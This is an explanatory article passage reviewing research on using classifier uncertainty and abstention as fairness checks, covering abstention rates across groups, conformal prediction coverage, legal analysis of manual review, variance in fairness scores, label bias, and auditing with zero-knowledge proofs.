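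The benchmark also showed that a classifier's uncertainty about a person can depend on arbitrary settings. Rosenblatt and Witter varied the depth of the decision trees in their classifiers, which barely changed the overall accuracy. But with one ensemble method from earlier fairness research, the uncertainty score of the most affected person had a standard deviation of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, so whether that person got a prediction could depend on a setting that an engineer chose for convenience.

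The results for the five regression datasets look better, partly because of how the gap between groups is measured. Rosenblatt and Witter compare the groups' predicted distributions after spreading out each prediction according to its uncertainty. On data about law students, this reduced the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distributions from 0.965 to 0.196. But spreading predictions out makes the groups overlap more even if the predictions stay the same. If a model predicts 1 for everyone in one group and 2 for everyone in the other, the gap is 1. Giving every prediction a standard deviation of 1 reduces the gap to 0.38, although the model still predicts twice as much for the second group.

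Later work has looked at who gets no prediction. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict students' answers and abstain on the most uncertain 20% of cases. The abstention rate was 19% to 22% for female students, male students and those of unspecified gender. It was 15% to 18% in school years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% in years 9 to 11. The paper doesn't count these differences as unfair, on the grounds that no group had more abstentions than the difficulty of its cases would explain.

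A developer can instead cap the error rate separately for each group, but then the classifier may answer a smaller share of cases in some groups than in others. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 5% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, and the cap is 10%. In a group with 80 easy and 20 hard cases, it can answer all 100. In a group with 50 of each, it can answer only about 62. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its own method has this effect and advises developers to monitor how many people in each group get an answer.

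Abstention still has a role in fairness. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* cites a proof that a classifier can't always satisfy criteria such as equalised odds if it has to decide every case.

### What happens to the people it flags

The effect on people also depends on what happens after the classifier abstains. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this under UK law, using hypothetical systems for loans and sentencing. Members of a group that is scarce in the training data are more likely to get uncertain predictions, and then face a slower manual review and depend more on an individual loan officer's judgement. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, which covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The lender could defend the rule as a proportionate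 way to reduce errors, but it would have to explain why a less harmful alternative wouldn't do.

One alternative is to show the uncertain prediction with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues consider this easier to defend because everyone goes through the same process and the loan officer keeps the information, but they don't claim it leads to better decisions. An officer might take the warning as a reason to reject someone the model would have approved with some doubt. They cite a study in which most of lenders' decisions to overrule a model were either no better than random or favoured already advantaged groups.

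The reviewer also may not have a better answer than the model's, because nobody can look up whether someone will repay a loan or reoffend in the future. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing if the report carried five written warnings, but Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges more sceptical of a score they have already seen.

### Equal coverage and unequal explanations

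Some systems express uncertainty by listing several possible classes. Conformal prediction, the usual method, builds these lists so that at least, for example, 90% of them contain the right class. This guarantee applies only to the population as a whole. If the lists contain the right class for 92% of a majority that makes up four-fifths of the patients, and for 82% of the minority, the overall figure is still 90%.

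Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, describes two drawbacks of equalising this coverage. To raise coverage for the minority, the system has to give longer lists, such as "healthy, mild or severe" instead of "healthy or mild". In experiments that Cresswell cites, people made more accurate decisions with shorter lists, so longer lists for one group can widen the gap between groups in the accuracy of the final decisions. Calibrating each group separately also leaves fewer records per group, which makes the coverage less predictable.

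Cresswell cites research in which common methods for explaining neural networks were often less faithful for some groups than for others. An explanation may also fail to show that a model relies on a sensitive feature such as race. These findings concern explanations of predictions, but many uncertainty attributions use the same tools. If a lender's explanations are least faithful for the group with the worst predictions, checking them could wrongly reassure the lender that the model is fair.

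### Uncertainty about the fairness score

A fairness score is itself an estimate from limited data. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, measured how much it can vary. They trained models with a target for unfairness, which is roughly the share of a model's explanatory power that comes from race, sex and age. Their procedure has three steps:

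1. Draw a random sample of the records, with repeats, and split it into a training part and a validation part.
2. Draw many new samples from the training part, and train a model on each with the same target.
3. Measure the unfairness of each model on the validation part, then repeat the whole procedure with new samples.

The resulting scores were centred near the target, but some were above it. A developer who has to stay below a legal limit should therefore set a target below that limit, by a margin that depends on the data.

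The variation was large for COMPAS, which had 5,855 defendants. The estimated effects in models with targets of 0.2 and 0.5 overlapped so much that the researchers couldn't tell the models apart. With 20,800 law students, they could distinguish even models with neighbouring targets. Besides differing in size, the two datasets required different kinds of model and different measures of unfairness. Some combinations of race and sex in the COMPAS data included only two people.

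Panero and colleagues conclude that "this model is fair enough" is a statement about probability, and that developers should report at least an interval. This uncertainty differs from the kind an entropy score measures, because a model can be very certain about each defendant while its developers remain unsure how fairly it treats defendants as a group.

### Models that are confidently unfair

The most serious objection to using uncertainty as a fairness check is that a classifier can learn a prejudice without being uncertain. Suppose a bank's loan officers rejected almost everyone from one district, whatever their income. A classifier trained on their decisions might give a new applicant from that district a 99% probability of rejection. The entropy would be only 0.056, and the members of an ensemble would agree, so there would be almost no uncertainty to attribute to the applicant's address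 or anything else. The classifier would also pass a calibration test, even one limited to that district, because the test would compare its predictions with the same officers' decisions.

If only half the officers had been prejudiced, a creditworthy applicant from the district might get a probability of 50%, and the entropy would be 0.693. Uncertainty can therefore reveal prejudice that varies between decision-makers, but not prejudice they all share.

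Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in an experiment reported in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. They trained networks to decide which pixels in photographs of faces belong to a labelled region. In the training labels, they shrank the region for some of the women's photographs but left the men's unchanged. They then used confident learning to find pixels whose labels contradicted the network's confident predictions.

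The method worked well when a quarter or half of the women's labels were wrong. With correct labels, the disputed area was about 3% of the region for both sexes. For women, it rose to 9.3% when a quarter of their labels were wrong and 15.0% when half were wrong, while for men it stayed at about 3%. When all the women's labels were wrong, the network learned the smaller regions as correct, and the signal weakened. As the share of wrong labels went from half to all, the number of disputed pixels fell from about 126 million to 36 million, while the true gap in accuracy between men and women rose from 5.5 to 21.0 percentage points.

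A conventional fairness test had the same weakness. When the share of wrong labels rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against those labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

Defenders of uncertainty measures reply that uncertainty is only one check among several. Kuzucu and colleagues present their measure as a complement to the standard ones, since a model can pass either kind of test and fail the other. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, combine the two for language models. They use pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, and ask the model which of two workers, such as a doctor or a nurse, the pronoun refers to. Each answer scores between 0 and 1 if it is right and between 0 and −1 if it is wrong, with more certain answers further from zero. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the scores for the two versions,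 the fairness of the pair is

$$U = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}|D_A - D_B|$$

On the new measure, a model that is right about "her" with a certainty of 0.9 and wrong about "his" with a certainty of 0.9 scores 0.1. If its certainty about the wrong answer is only 0.1, it scores 0.5. Equalised odds would give both models the same score. In a test of ten language models, the new measure detected confident errors by Mistral-7B that equalised odds had missed. One limitation is that a model that is equally certain of a wrong answer in both versions gets a perfect score of 1.

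The reply is reasonable, but most of the other checks rely on labels too. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that popular fairness measures, including calibration, assume that the labels are true, and that researchers rarely measure whether they are. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) tries to correct for biased labels by giving some training examples more weight, but it has to assume how the bias arose. To detect the loan officers' prejudice, the bank would need evidence that didn't come from them, such as the repayment records of similar people who borrowed elsewhere.

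### False uncertainty and outside verification

An operator can also use uncertainty as an excuse for unequal treatment. A lender that tampers with its model in the way Rabanser describes could send the affected applicants to a burdensome review and call this caution. Comparing average uncertainty by group might reveal the difference in uncertainty, but it would suggest the wrong cause, such as a lack of data about those applicants.

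A calibration test can detect the tampering, but the lender could report false results. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that an outside auditor supply the test records, with known outcomes. To keep the model secret, the lender can provide a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to let the auditor confirm that the results came from the model without seeing how the model works.

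The proof took less than a second per record for small models that use tables of data. For a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, the researchers reported 333 seconds per image. At that rate, checking 1,000 images one after another would take almost four days.

The check works only if the auditor's records include enough of the affected people. Such records could be hard to get for loans, because a lender can observe repayment only by people who received a loan. A model can also be badly calibrated by accident, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the operator intended to discriminate.
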